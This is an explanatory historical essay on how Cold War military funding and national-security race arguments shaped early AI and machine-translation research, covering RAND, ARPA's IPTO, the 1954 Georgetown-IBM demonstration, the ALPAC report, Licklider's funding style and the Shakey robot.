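# How National-Security Framing Shaped the Goals of AI Research, from the Cold War to the Race with China

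## How a sponsor's reasons can steer a research field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. The field got its name in 1955, and for roughly the next three decades the military provided most of its American funding. Officials and researchers often defended the spending by pointing to a rival, at first the Soviet Union and in the 1980s also Japan. The argument has since returned with China as the rival, although private companies now pay for most of the work.

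Historians disagree about how military funding affected AI research. Some think it steered the field towards the needs of the Cold War, while others think researchers took the Pentagon's money and pursued their own interests. Both sides can cite documents and careers that support their view. Judging between them requires a clear account of what it would mean for a sponsor to shape a field, and of what evidence would show it.

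### A military purpose and a race

National-security framing means presenting a technology mainly as a matter of protecting the state against rivals. It was widespread in American science after the Second World War. The law that set up the Navy's research office in 1946 tied science to "the preservation of national security", as quoted in Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. Even the civilian National Science Foundation was founded partly to secure the national defence, according to The Science Coalition's *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*.

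The race argument is the narrower claim that a rival is close behind or already ahead, so one's own side must go faster. It combines a factual claim about the rival with a conclusion about speed, and a military project does not need either.

Whirlwind, an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an example. According to the account in *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, the project began in 1944 because the Navy wanted one flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, instead of a new machine for every design. This reason did not depend on an enemy building a better simulator. Costs then far exceeded the plan, and the Navy's research office intended to cut the yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 for 1951. The project survived because George Valley, an MIT physicist who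 led an air-defence committee, saw that the machine could help track Soviet bombers and persuaded the Air Force to fund it. The project was now justified by the threat of Soviet attack, but still not by any claim that the Soviets were ahead in computing.

That sort of claim arrived with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had cut military research spending in 1953. After Sputnik, according to a history from the optics society Optica, his administration feared that the country was falling behind in space and raised funding for physics and engineering, including education. The race argument thus affected funding well beyond weapons. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) notes that recent talk of an AI race is also broad and only sometimes military. It considers the risks of the race narrative separately from those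 of an actual race, which is important because a false claim about a rival can still change a budget.

### The sponsors and the scale of their money

A handful of American organisations recur in this history.

- The Office of Naval Research (ONR), founded in 1946 to keep scientists working on military problems after the war, paid for mathematics, conferences and early computers.
- The RAND Corporation began in 1946 as an Air Force project to study intercontinental warfare, became an independent non-profit, and worked for the Air Force alone until 1956.
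- The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which took the name DARPA in 1972, opened in 1958 with orders to prevent any more technological surprises like Sputnik.
- ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), opened in 1962, became the main funder of American computing and AI research.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), created in 1950, was the civilian funder of basic science across many fields.

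ONR and IPTO largely let their own programme managers decide which work to fund. NSF relied on peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal, and spread its grants over many universities.

Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM. Official figures support this. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*, which counts mostly money committed, puts the share for national defence at 84.9% in 1955 and 80.9% in 1960. By 1965, with the civilian space programme well under way, it had dropped to 50.2%. The White House's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, which counts money spent, gives between 73% and 84% for individual years in the 1950s. Both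 series include work on atomic weapons outside the Defense Department, which alone accounted for roughly 66% to 78%.

That 80% means less than it may seem to, because most of the money went into building things like missiles and aircraft. In 1956 only 26% of federal research and development money went to research and 65% to development, according to the same statistics centre's *Since the 1950s, Federal R&D Funding Has Shifted from Development to Research* (2025). AI received a tiny share of the total. But some university fields depended almost completely on the military. Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's figures, which put the military share of academic physics research funding at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

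Dependence on that scale lets a sponsor steer a field, though the sponsor may not use that power. Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* describes physics in these years as flourishing and growing more diverse, both in particle physics and in branches that bore directly on security, such as microelectronics. For comparison, industry now funds about three-quarters of American research and development and the federal government less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026).

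### Three kinds of AI

In symbolic AI, a programmer represents facts as symbols and gives the machine explicit rules for reasoning with them. If a program has the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can derive that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Real problems have too many possible steps for a program to try them all, so programmers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb that are quick but sometimes wrong.

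A neural network learns its rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the network is given an example, such as a picture of a letter, and produces an answer. A training procedure compares that answer with the right one, adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. What the network has learned is stored in those strengths, so it is hard to interpret. The most important early neural networks were the perceptrons that Frank Rosenblatt built in a university laboratory with Navy money. Symbolic AI nevertheless dominated the period of military funding, while neural networks underlie today's leading systems.

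An expert system is a symbolic program that applies rules taken from human specialists. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. MYCIN, which followed in 1972, helped physicians diagnose blood infections. Its designers kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so other people could replace them with rules from another field. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) recounts that these systems had a weakness the AI pioneer John McCarthy called brittleness, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make the rules obsolete.

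### Five ways a sponsor can matter

A sponsor steers a field most obviously by choosing which projects to pay for. Some of the best evidence comes from oceanography, where the US Navy was the main American funder. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed to look for giant deep-sea animals with Alvin, a small research submarine that the Navy had financed. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, he had to wait because the Navy urgently needed to understand the sea floor and the water its submarines moved through, and sea life was a much lower priority.

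A sponsor also decides which people and laboratories grow. IPTO concentrated its money on a few places, above all MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Research Council notes that IPTO could do this because its spending was justified by defence, so it didn't have to consider geographical fairness as NSF did. Students trained in those laboratories carried their methods to other universities, so a sponsor's influence can outlast any single grant.

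A sponsor also steers a field by choosing which tasks count as success. When DARPA returned to large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, it began working with the government's standards bureau to hold yearly tests on common material. Every group could see what worked and quickly adopted it, and products improved. The National Research Council adds that the tests "may also have narrowed the scope of approaches taken". Both effects come from judging every group by the same score, which leaves little support for an approach that would do badly for five years before it did well.

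Sponsors influence which dangers researchers study, and this influence is the most easily missed because studies that were never done leave nothing to examine. The historian Naomi Oreskes found that American oceanographers had almost entirely neglected the effects of underwater sound on marine mammals. In a review of her *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge stress her point that the neglect of marine biology discouraged research on harm from the Navy's technology. That changed only when physical oceanographers proposed tracking climate change by using sound to measure the ocean's temperature, and public pressure forced them to study the effects on the animals first.

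Finally, a sponsor can influence only the words that researchers use to justify work they would have done anyway. Gläser and Laudel (2016) call this "window dressing" in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how funding and policy affect what scientists study. They also describe researchers who "bootleg" money from an existing grant to start something new. Project MAC, an MIT programme begun in 1963 that let many people share one computer, was justified in military terms as research on command and control, the direction of forces by their commanders. But J.C.R. Licklider, the IPTO head who started it, had the much broader goal of creating a new way for people to work with computers.

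### An invented laboratory

Suppose six people at a university want to write a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles, because they think puzzles reveal how planning works. They apply to a naval office for money and include a page about loading supply ships, which also involves moving things around in a tight space. The office pays. Three years later the laboratory has a better puzzle solver, and the Navy loads its ships as it did before. If a charity had paid instead, the same six people would have written the same program without the page about ships, so the framing raised the money but did not change the research.

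Any one detail of this story could be different. The office could turn down the laboratory's other proposal, on how children learn words, and end that project. It could like the puzzle solver so much that the staff grows from six to thirty and their students fill the new posts at other universities, while a group across town that works on learning machines closes. It could renew the grant only if the program cuts loading time by a tenth, so the six abandon their general method for tricks specific to crates. Or it could pay for a study of whether an enemy could tamper with the loading plans, while nobody pays to find out what happens when a crew trusts a plan that is simply wrong.

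In each changed version, a different sponsor would have led to different research, but the application would still include the page about ships. A historian who found only the application could not tell which version had happened, so military language in a proposal is poor evidence of military influence.

A security justification that researchers include in a proposal only for show may become a contract condition a decade later. Gläser and Laudel cite the sociologist Arie Rip on the "promise-requirement cycle", in which scientists make promises to win funding, the promises become expectations, and the field then has to meet them.

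Scientists' own accounts do not settle whether a sponsor steered their research. Oceanographers liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", meaning that they had pretended their work had a naval purpose in order to get funding. Oreskes argues that they instead played down, after the fact, how far military interests had influenced them. Watkins and Ohnesorge list some of her explanations, including self-delusion and a wish to seem trustworthy. The most interesting is that many of the scientists shared the Navy's anti-communism and so took its priorities for granted, which would explain why they did not feel steered.

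### Two tests

Researchers' actions are better evidence of a sponsor's influence than their proposals or later recollections. A historian can check whether researchers' goals changed when funding terms changed, and whether researchers with other sponsors chose different goals.

In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. American research in the field declined until 2003, which suggests that the restriction mattered. It recovered between 2004 and 2007, thanks to international collaboration and elite universities with easy access to other money. With other funding available, the restriction redirected some researchers but had much less effect on the country's research as a whole.

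A before-and-after comparison can mislead on its own. In 1989 Spain began paying academics more if they published in international journals. Publications rose, and one group of analysts credited the scheme, but critics then found a similar rise among researchers it did not cover. Gläser and Laudel, who recount the dispute, conclude that little is known yet about how policy affects the content of research. A clear answer about the Cold War's effect therefore seems less likely.

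Comparing sponsors is difficult because researchers partly choose their funders, so two groups may have differed before either received any money. Also, a different sponsor isn't always a civilian one. When Michael Stonebraker, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sought support for a new kind of database, DARPA and ONR declined because the Defense Department was already funding other database work. NSF funded the work, but so did an Air Force office and another branch of the Navy, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). A military office's refusal may therefore reflect only its view of its own portfolio rather than the military's judgment of the idea.

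For early AI, the bigger problem is that there are few researchers to compare. The military paid for so much of the work that few had other backers. The exceptions were a summer workshop funded by a private foundation, some company laboratories, groups abroad, and a few projects with money from civilian agencies. One of those projects, DENDRAL, got part of its first funding from NASA, which expected to land unmanned craft on other planets and had its own reasons to want a machine that could do chemistry.

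## The first AI programs and Russian translation, 1950 to 1966

Two lines of research from the 1950s come close to providing the comparison that early AI mostly lacks. Both used computers to handle symbols instead of numbers, and both got their money mainly from the military. In one, a handful of researchers wanted to learn how people solve problems, a goal they largely set themselves. In the other, researchers tried to make a machine translate Russian into English because defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science. By 1966 the agencies had lost faith in machine translation, while AI had more money than ever.

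### What air defence gave Newell and Simon

Allen Newell, a young mathematician at RAND, helped set up its Systems Research Laboratory in the early 1950s. The laboratory simulated streams of aircraft to study how the crew of an air-defence radar station worked together under strain. Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw made a calculating machine print the radar pictures as maps instead of columns of figures, an early sign that such machines could work with symbols of any kind. Herbert Simon, who had trained in political science and economics and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, became a RAND consultant in 1951 and met Newell there.

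The laboratory's work fed into the largest computing project of the decade. SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers that combined reports from many radars into one picture of the sky, so that Air Force officers could direct fighters towards Soviet bombers. It grew out of Whirlwind, the MIT computer saved by its use in air defence. In 1957 RAND turned the laboratory into a separate organisation, the System Development Corporation, which wrote programs for SAGE. IBM built the computers. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM earned more from such custom military systems during the 1950s than from its standard models. Spending on AI looks small compared with those military sales.

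Newell and Simon therefore met through air defence work, which also gave them a skilled programmer and access to one of the few suitable computers in the country. But when they began working together in 1955 on simulating human thought, they turned to logic rather than a problem from air defence.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist, which was working in 1956, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from a theorem, searching for an established statement that implied it, and then tried to prove any missing steps. It proved 38 of the book's first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof for one of them, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

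The General Problem Solver (GPS), first run in 1957, applied one method to many kinds of problem. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and tried a rule that usually removed that kind of difference. If the rule could not yet be applied, GPS first tried to solve the smaller problem of making it applicable. Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis.

One exercise, part of which appears in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, is to turn the statement "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", which means the same thing.

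1. R stands on the wrong side. GPS applies a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and", which gives "if not P then Q, and R".
2. The left half now contains "if ... then" where the target has "or". GPS considers a rule that does not fit an "if ... then" statement, calculates that making it fit would be no easier than the problem it already has, and drops it. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q".
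3. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and reaches the target.

A program that tried all ten of its rules at every step would face up to 1,000 sequences for a three-step proof and up to a million for a six-step proof. GPS avoided most of these by considering only rules that reduced a difference between the current state and the goal. This heuristic fails on problems that can be solved only by first increasing that difference.

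According to the National Research Council, the Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist through RAND, and the Air Force and Navy funded most of Newell and Simon's AI work at Carnegie until the early 1960s. But their stated aim was psychological. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, published in a psychology journal, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) called for a theory that would predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which processes produced that performance. Newell later stressed that the research followed the agenda of Carnegie's business school, which wanted a quantitative science of decision-making and was also heavily funded by the Ford Foundation.

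Newell's recollection alone would be weak evidence, since oceanographers said similar things about their Navy funding. But the 1958 paper was written at the time and fits his account. The Air Force also had its own reasons to care about how people and organisations make decisions, so its goals and the researchers' may simply have overlapped.

### Dartmouth and IBM

Other sponsors funded research with much the same goal in the mid-1950s. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together the people interested in machine intelligence for a summer, and wrote a proposal with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two officers of the Rockefeller Foundation, Warren Weaver and Robert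 Morison, had doubts, but the foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and expenses. Companies paid for their own staff.

Newell and Simon presented their Air Force-funded work at the 1956 workshop, and it already fit the workshop's purpose. Private money had also supported much of the research that led up to the workshop. This is good evidence that fear of the Soviet Union did not create the goal of general machine intelligence.

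The private money did not last. Rockefeller had paid for only one summer. IBM looked more promising, because Rochester and his colleagues did some of the earliest research there and the company welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories after the workshop. But its interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI, although some work on checkers and chess continued.

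By then McCarthy and Minsky were working at MIT. In 1957 Jerome Wiesner, who ran the university's military-funded Research Laboratory of Electronics, verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return they would help supervise six mathematics students. The National Research Council mentions no military task in the agreement. The Navy was also paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron, so military sponsors were not yet backing only symbolic AI. Anyone who wanted to do AI on a larger scale now found these sponsors hard to avoid, but they were asking for very little.

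### Sixty Russian sentences

Warren Weaver, one of the doubters at the Rockefeller Foundation, had started the work on machine translation. He raised the idea in a 1947 letter to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who was by then refusing military work. A memorandum Weaver circulated in 1949 set off research at several universities. At the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in 1952, a Defense Department official said that his department, and probably other agencies, would pay for projects.

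The money came after a publicity event, which Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs from newspapers and the participants' papers. Léon Dostert, who had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war, trained linguists for government service at Georgetown University. He went to the MIT conference as a sceptic and left wanting to show that machine translation could work. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM and an old friend, agreed to help. Dostert chose Russian because the American government was worried about how little it knew of Soviet activities.

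On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 translated Russian sentences into English as an operator who knew no Russian entered them. The press release put the number of sentences at more than sixty. Most were about organic chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content", and about a dozen covered general subjects. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately.

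The program's rules let it choose between at most two English meanings for a Russian word and swap neighbouring words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean coal or angle, and the program used the ending to choose between them. Other choices depended on code numbers that the linguist Paul Garvin had attached to words in the dictionary. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on the code of the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The program would have printed "appears" after "Vladimir" even in sentences where "constitutes" was correct.

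Dostert and Garvin had picked the sentences to illustrate certain grammatical problems and avoided many others. The set had no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and almost every verb was in the third person. Hutchins judges that the chemistry part was a real, if very narrow, system because it could have handled new sentences built on the same patterns. Garvin had written the dictionary entries for the general sentences specifically for the demonstration.

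Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he also forecast that machines might be translating texts in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years", and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Most newspapers repeated his optimistic claims.

The 1954 demonstration then won Georgetown funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's. The money came at first through the National Science Foundation. The new team studied the coding of the demonstration system for a few months and abandoned its method.

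Other agencies followed. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee the sponsors later asked to review the field, counted $19.8 million in federal support over roughly a decade. The Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, of which $9.6 million came from the Air Force. NSF spent $6.6 million, and the CIA spent $1.3 million directly. Air Force spending rose from $400,000 in the 1956 budget year to $1.5 million in 1959, the first full budget year after Sputnik, but it had already been rising before the launch.

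The New York demonstration, aimed at the problem of Soviet secrecy, also encouraged a Soviet programme. Dmitri Panov, who directed a Soviet institute for scientific information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. Later that year he wrote a survey that led the KGB to support research in Moscow, where his group began translating English into Russian. Anthony Oettinger, who led the translation group at Harvard, complained of "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain (Oettinger 1963).

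### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, had held the first job in machine translation, in Wiesner's MIT laboratory in 1951. In late 1958 he visited nearly all the main American groups for a survey sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. According to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the field had grown from perhaps three full-time workers in 1952 to between 200 and 250. Worldwide spending had reached about $3 million a year, half of it American. Bar-Hillel thought early progress had misled people, because the many problems researchers had solved were the easy ones.

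His best-known argument, in an appendix titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen," and ends with John very happy.

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. An English reader of the story immediately picks the enclosure. Weaver had suggested in his memorandum that an ambiguous word's meaning would always be clear if enough of the words around it were considered. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for intelligent readers. The story doesn't mention the size of pens. The reader already knows that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and no dictionary or grammar of the time contained that fact for a machine to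 use.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He thought this was hopeless because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. He allowed that a machine might one day do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed how to make it draw the right inferences at the right moment.

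He also explained why researchers felt closer to success than they were. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three possible meanings each, only 81 renderings remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the job looks almost finished. But those four words are the ones that simple methods could not settle, and they may take many times the effort of all the others.

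Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. Machine translation could therefore still be useful, but his argument implies that nobody could promise the quality of a human translator without a person checking the output. He was right that programs lacked the ordinary knowledge about boxes and playpens needed to choose the right meaning of "pen", but wrong to say that no "imaginable" program could do it. Current language models handle the sentence easily after training on vast amounts of text, which reflects a great deal of that knowledge.

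Some groups wanted programs that always printed one smooth translation, even if a few sentences in every text were wrong. Bar-Hillel warned that this was dangerous for the agencies, because a reader would have no way to spot the errors and might act on them. He preferred a machine that printed several options when a translation was uncertain and let a human editor choose.

### Who wanted full automation?

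The agencies' need determined the languages and favoured scientific texts, but it did not require a machine that could translate without human help. Bar-Hillel thought the researchers had misled both themselves and their sponsors about this, partly because helping a human translator seemed an unworthy challenge. West Germany's armed forces also needed translations, and they used a computer to assist their human translators. It printed a list of the technical terms in each document with German equivalents. In a small trial, translators without the list took 66% more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

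Comparing American groups by sponsor gives another hint. One of the four Georgetown teams told Bar-Hillel that fully automatic, high-quality translation was near, while the Harvard group had accepted that the machine would have to work with a human editor. By ALPAC's accounts, more than nine-tenths of Georgetown's federal money came from the CIA, and more than four-fifths of Harvard's came from NSF. Perhaps a sponsor with an urgent need rewards bold promises. But Dostert had preferred public demonstrations to theory before the CIA funded him, so the agency may have chosen someone who was already optimistic.

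### The committee's sums

In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and NSF had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. The committee thought an agency could support such research either as challenging science broadly relevant to its mission or because it promised to save money or meet an operational need soon. Since the sponsors had mostly funded machine translation for practical reasons, ALPAC judged it on those grounds.

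The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent documents to freelance translators, had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. No intelligence organisation that the committee met was asking for more money for human translation, and some witnesses said analysts would not have time to read more translations. A scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

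The Air Force had been running a translation system at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base since February 1964, with human editors correcting its output. The committee compared the system's cost with that of the alternatives.

| Way of translating Russian | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine with human editors | $36 |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 |
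| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 |

The last figure is based on English words and the others on Russian words. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, so the real gap was somewhat smaller, though still large. Machine translation was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document, whereas the freelance service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The machine translations were also poor. In a test on physics texts, people who read the raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output cut the comprehension loss to 13%. The committee also printed four systems' versions of a Russian article on space biology. In one, guinea pigs became "the maritime piglets", and in another, the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics".

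Some of this evidence was weaker than the rest. The committee asked seven editors to rank five Air Force translations against five from the freelance service. The freelance translations ranked higher, but by the committee's own statistics the difference could have been due to chance. One of the Air Force translations was an unedited human draft, and it ranked last. Hutchins objects to another of the committee's comparisons, between the clumsy output of 1964 and the neat sentences of 1954. Dostert and Garvin had built the earlier system for those sentences, so the comparison did not show that the field had gone backwards.

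The argument about cost and demand did not depend on either comparison. Even insiders had lost confidence in the technology. Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration, told the committee that he would not advise his company to open a machine-translation service. The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

Pierce's committee wanted the research to continue. It considered the effect on linguistics the most important result of the effort. Once computers began to parse ordinary sentences, for instance, linguists discovered that far more sentences were grammatically ambiguous than they had thought. Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, preferably from the NSF, and the Academy attached this advice to the report because it feared that readers would otherwise cut all funding.

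American funding for machine translation still dried up, though less suddenly than later accounts suggest. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few places still working on it. Pangeanic, a translation company, notes that a project at Wayne State University also continued.

### Why AI survived

AI survived without keeping its promises. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations, a far bolder forecast than Dostert's. Communications of the ACM argues that machine translation was vulnerable to one critical report because it depended on a few military backers, but AI depended on them just as heavily.

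AI research had an advantage over machine translation because its sponsors had not asked for a product. Anyone could compare machine and human translations on quality and price. The Air Force was not buying proofs in logic, so nobody could show that the Logic Theorist was a bad bargain. If a committee had compared GPS with a competent clerk, it would probably have reached a verdict much like ALPAC's. Machine translation was also research into language, and it might have lasted longer if its sponsors had paid for it as science from the start.

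Timing also helped, because IBM lost interest in AI around 1960 and ARPA opened IPTO two years later with far more money. Licklider, IPTO's first head, funded AI without asking whether anyone could sell it. He had moved to IBM by the time ALPAC consulted him, and like Garvin, he said he would not advise his company to offer machine translation.

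## ARPA's open-ended money, 1957 to 1969, and the dispute over its influence

The Eisenhower administration created ARPA in response to Sputnik, but the race with the Soviet Union explains little about why the agency paid for AI. The administration wanted a space agency inside the Pentagon, and had ARPA report directly to the Secretary of Defense so that the Army, Navy and Air Force would not fight over it. NASA, founded in the same year as ARPA, soon took over the space work, leaving ARPA with missile defence, nuclear test detection and some materials research. ARPA's funding for AI grew out of a later concern about how a president could stay in control of his own forces.

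### What Licklider promised the Pentagon

In 1961 President Kennedy, as quoted by the National Research Council, called for command and control that would be more flexible, better protected and "under ultimate civilian authority at all times". He was making a national-security argument, but not one about a race. His request concerned the control of American weapons, and it would have made sense even if the Soviet Union had owned no computers.

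The Pentagon's research director gave the job to ARPA in June 1961, and ARPA ordered a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Defense Department. The study group finished that November (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). The group's ultimate goal was an automated command system, but it thought people commonly overrated what computers could already do, and it expected human staff to go on handling most of the information. It recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which AI researchers were already studying.

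Jack Ruina, who became ARPA's director in 1961, cared more about scientific quality than immediate military use. He set up IPTO to study the fundamental problems of computing, expecting the results to help commanders eventually. Licklider, a psychologist, arrived in October 1962 to run it. Ruina was busy with missile defence, which had a far larger budget, and mostly left Licklider alone.

Licklider had advised MIT's air-defence projects since 1951, and Kita traces his ideas about computing to that work. His 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System" proposed a network of computer centres for scientists and engineers, modelled on the Air Force's radar network. A year later he complained that SAGE used its human operators mainly for jobs that had proved too hard for the machine. He wanted a person and a computer to work through a problem together at a screen. He called this "man-computer symbiosis"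 and offered it to the Air Force as an alternative to full automation. He told the Air Force in 1958 that machines alone would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do much thinking of military significance, and in a 1960 paper he allowed that it might take 500.

Given these views, Licklider was unlikely to promise the Pentagon a machine that could do a general's job. The National Research Council writes that he presented AI in a 1964 paper as a key to advanced command and control systems. Kita finds a more careful claim in the same paper. Licklider wrote that AI would tackle "some of the problems that are basic in command and control", and that its researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant". In other words, the researchers had already chosen their problems, and Licklider was pointing out that the military had similar ones.

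Licklider gave the researchers the same message in April 1963, in a memorandum to the groups he was funding, with McCarthy, Minsky and Newell among the recipients. In *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting*, Licklider (1963) told them that the military greatly needed solutions to problems they would meet anyway when they tried to make good use of their new computers. He set them no military task in the memorandum, and wrote that ARPA could deal separately with any problem that turned up only in military work.

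Licklider's argument was reasonable for some of the work. Commanders and scientists both need to find information quickly and ask a computer questions without writing a program first. The military case for a theorem prover was much weaker, but Licklider set no deadline or required capability for that work, so AI avoided the kind of test that machine translation failed.

### Large grants and few questions

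Licklider divided his budget among a handful of organisations. ARPA could accept proposals that it had not requested, award a contract without a competition and promise money several years ahead. None of these procedures was new, but together they let one official build up a laboratory quickly. IPTO's budget reached $15 million in 1965, far more than the Navy spent on computing research. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to a column by the computing historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

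Eight of the first nine organisations that Licklider funded in 1963 worked on time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves. Four of the nine also received money for AI: Newell's group at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT and the System Development Corporation, which had programmed SAGE.

Project MAC at MIT had especially loose terms. Licklider wanted time-sharing, AI and good people, and a proposal that would impress readers in the Pentagon. MIT could largely decide which groups did what. About a third of the $2.3 million a year went to AI, with what the National Research Council calls "few specific objectives". That comes to roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for the Dartmouth workshop. Minsky remembered it as "your philanthropic institute run by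 your students with no constraints and no committees". He rarely had to choose between two projects because he could pay for both.

The Pentagon still required milestones in its paperwork. Licklider later recalled that he had practically written some proposals himself, because he could not get the researchers to see why they needed any. Some of the promises that laboratories made to ARPA therefore came largely from Licklider, the agency's own official.

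Licklider often directed the money toward his own goals. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wanted to study how people could work with a computer placed beside them. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a machine at the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica and use a time-sharing system that the company had not yet finished. Engelbart later described his first year as very unproductive. The 1961 study that led to IPTO had not mentioned time-sharing, and Kita points out that the early systems could not support the graphics that command and control needed. In this case, a military sponsor changed what a laboratory did for reasons that had little to do with the military's request.

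Personal acquaintance also influenced who received ARPA's money. Minsky had attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard in the 1940s, and both he and McCarthy had been consultants at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), where Licklider worked before ARPA. Licklider avoided funding BBN because of the conflict of interest, but he funded MIT heavily and later returned there to direct Project MAC. He also picked his own successor, Ivan Sutherland. A civilian agency with peer review would have found it harder to give so much to people its programme head already knew, and it might have been slower to back a field whose leaders were in their thirties.

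### A robot for reconnaissance

SRI also built Shakey, the first mobile robot that could plan its own route through a set of rooms. Charles Rosen, a physicist and neural-network researcher, had the idea in November 1963. The following April, his colleague Nilsson (1964) proposed it to the Pentagon's research director in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*. The proposal's ultimate objective was "automatic reconnaissance", according to extracts on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo. Some time between 1970 and 1980, the machines were to gather, process and transmit information "in a hostile environment".

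According to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, ARPA agreed to fund the work in 1966, and The Robot Report puts the grant at $750,000. The team built a wheeled machine that carried a camera and shook when it moved. The machine sent pictures by radio to a large computer, which sent back commands for its motors. It operated in a few indoor rooms containing large blocks, and a typical task was to go to a certain room and push a block to a doorway.

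The robot planned such tasks with a program called STRIPS. For every action, the programmers listed what had to be true beforehand, what would become true and what would stop being true. For example, to push a block into the next room, the robot had to be beside the block. Afterwards, the block would be in the new room and no longer in the old one. STRIPS put such actions in order using means-ends analysis, the method of Newell and Simon's earlier program, GPS.

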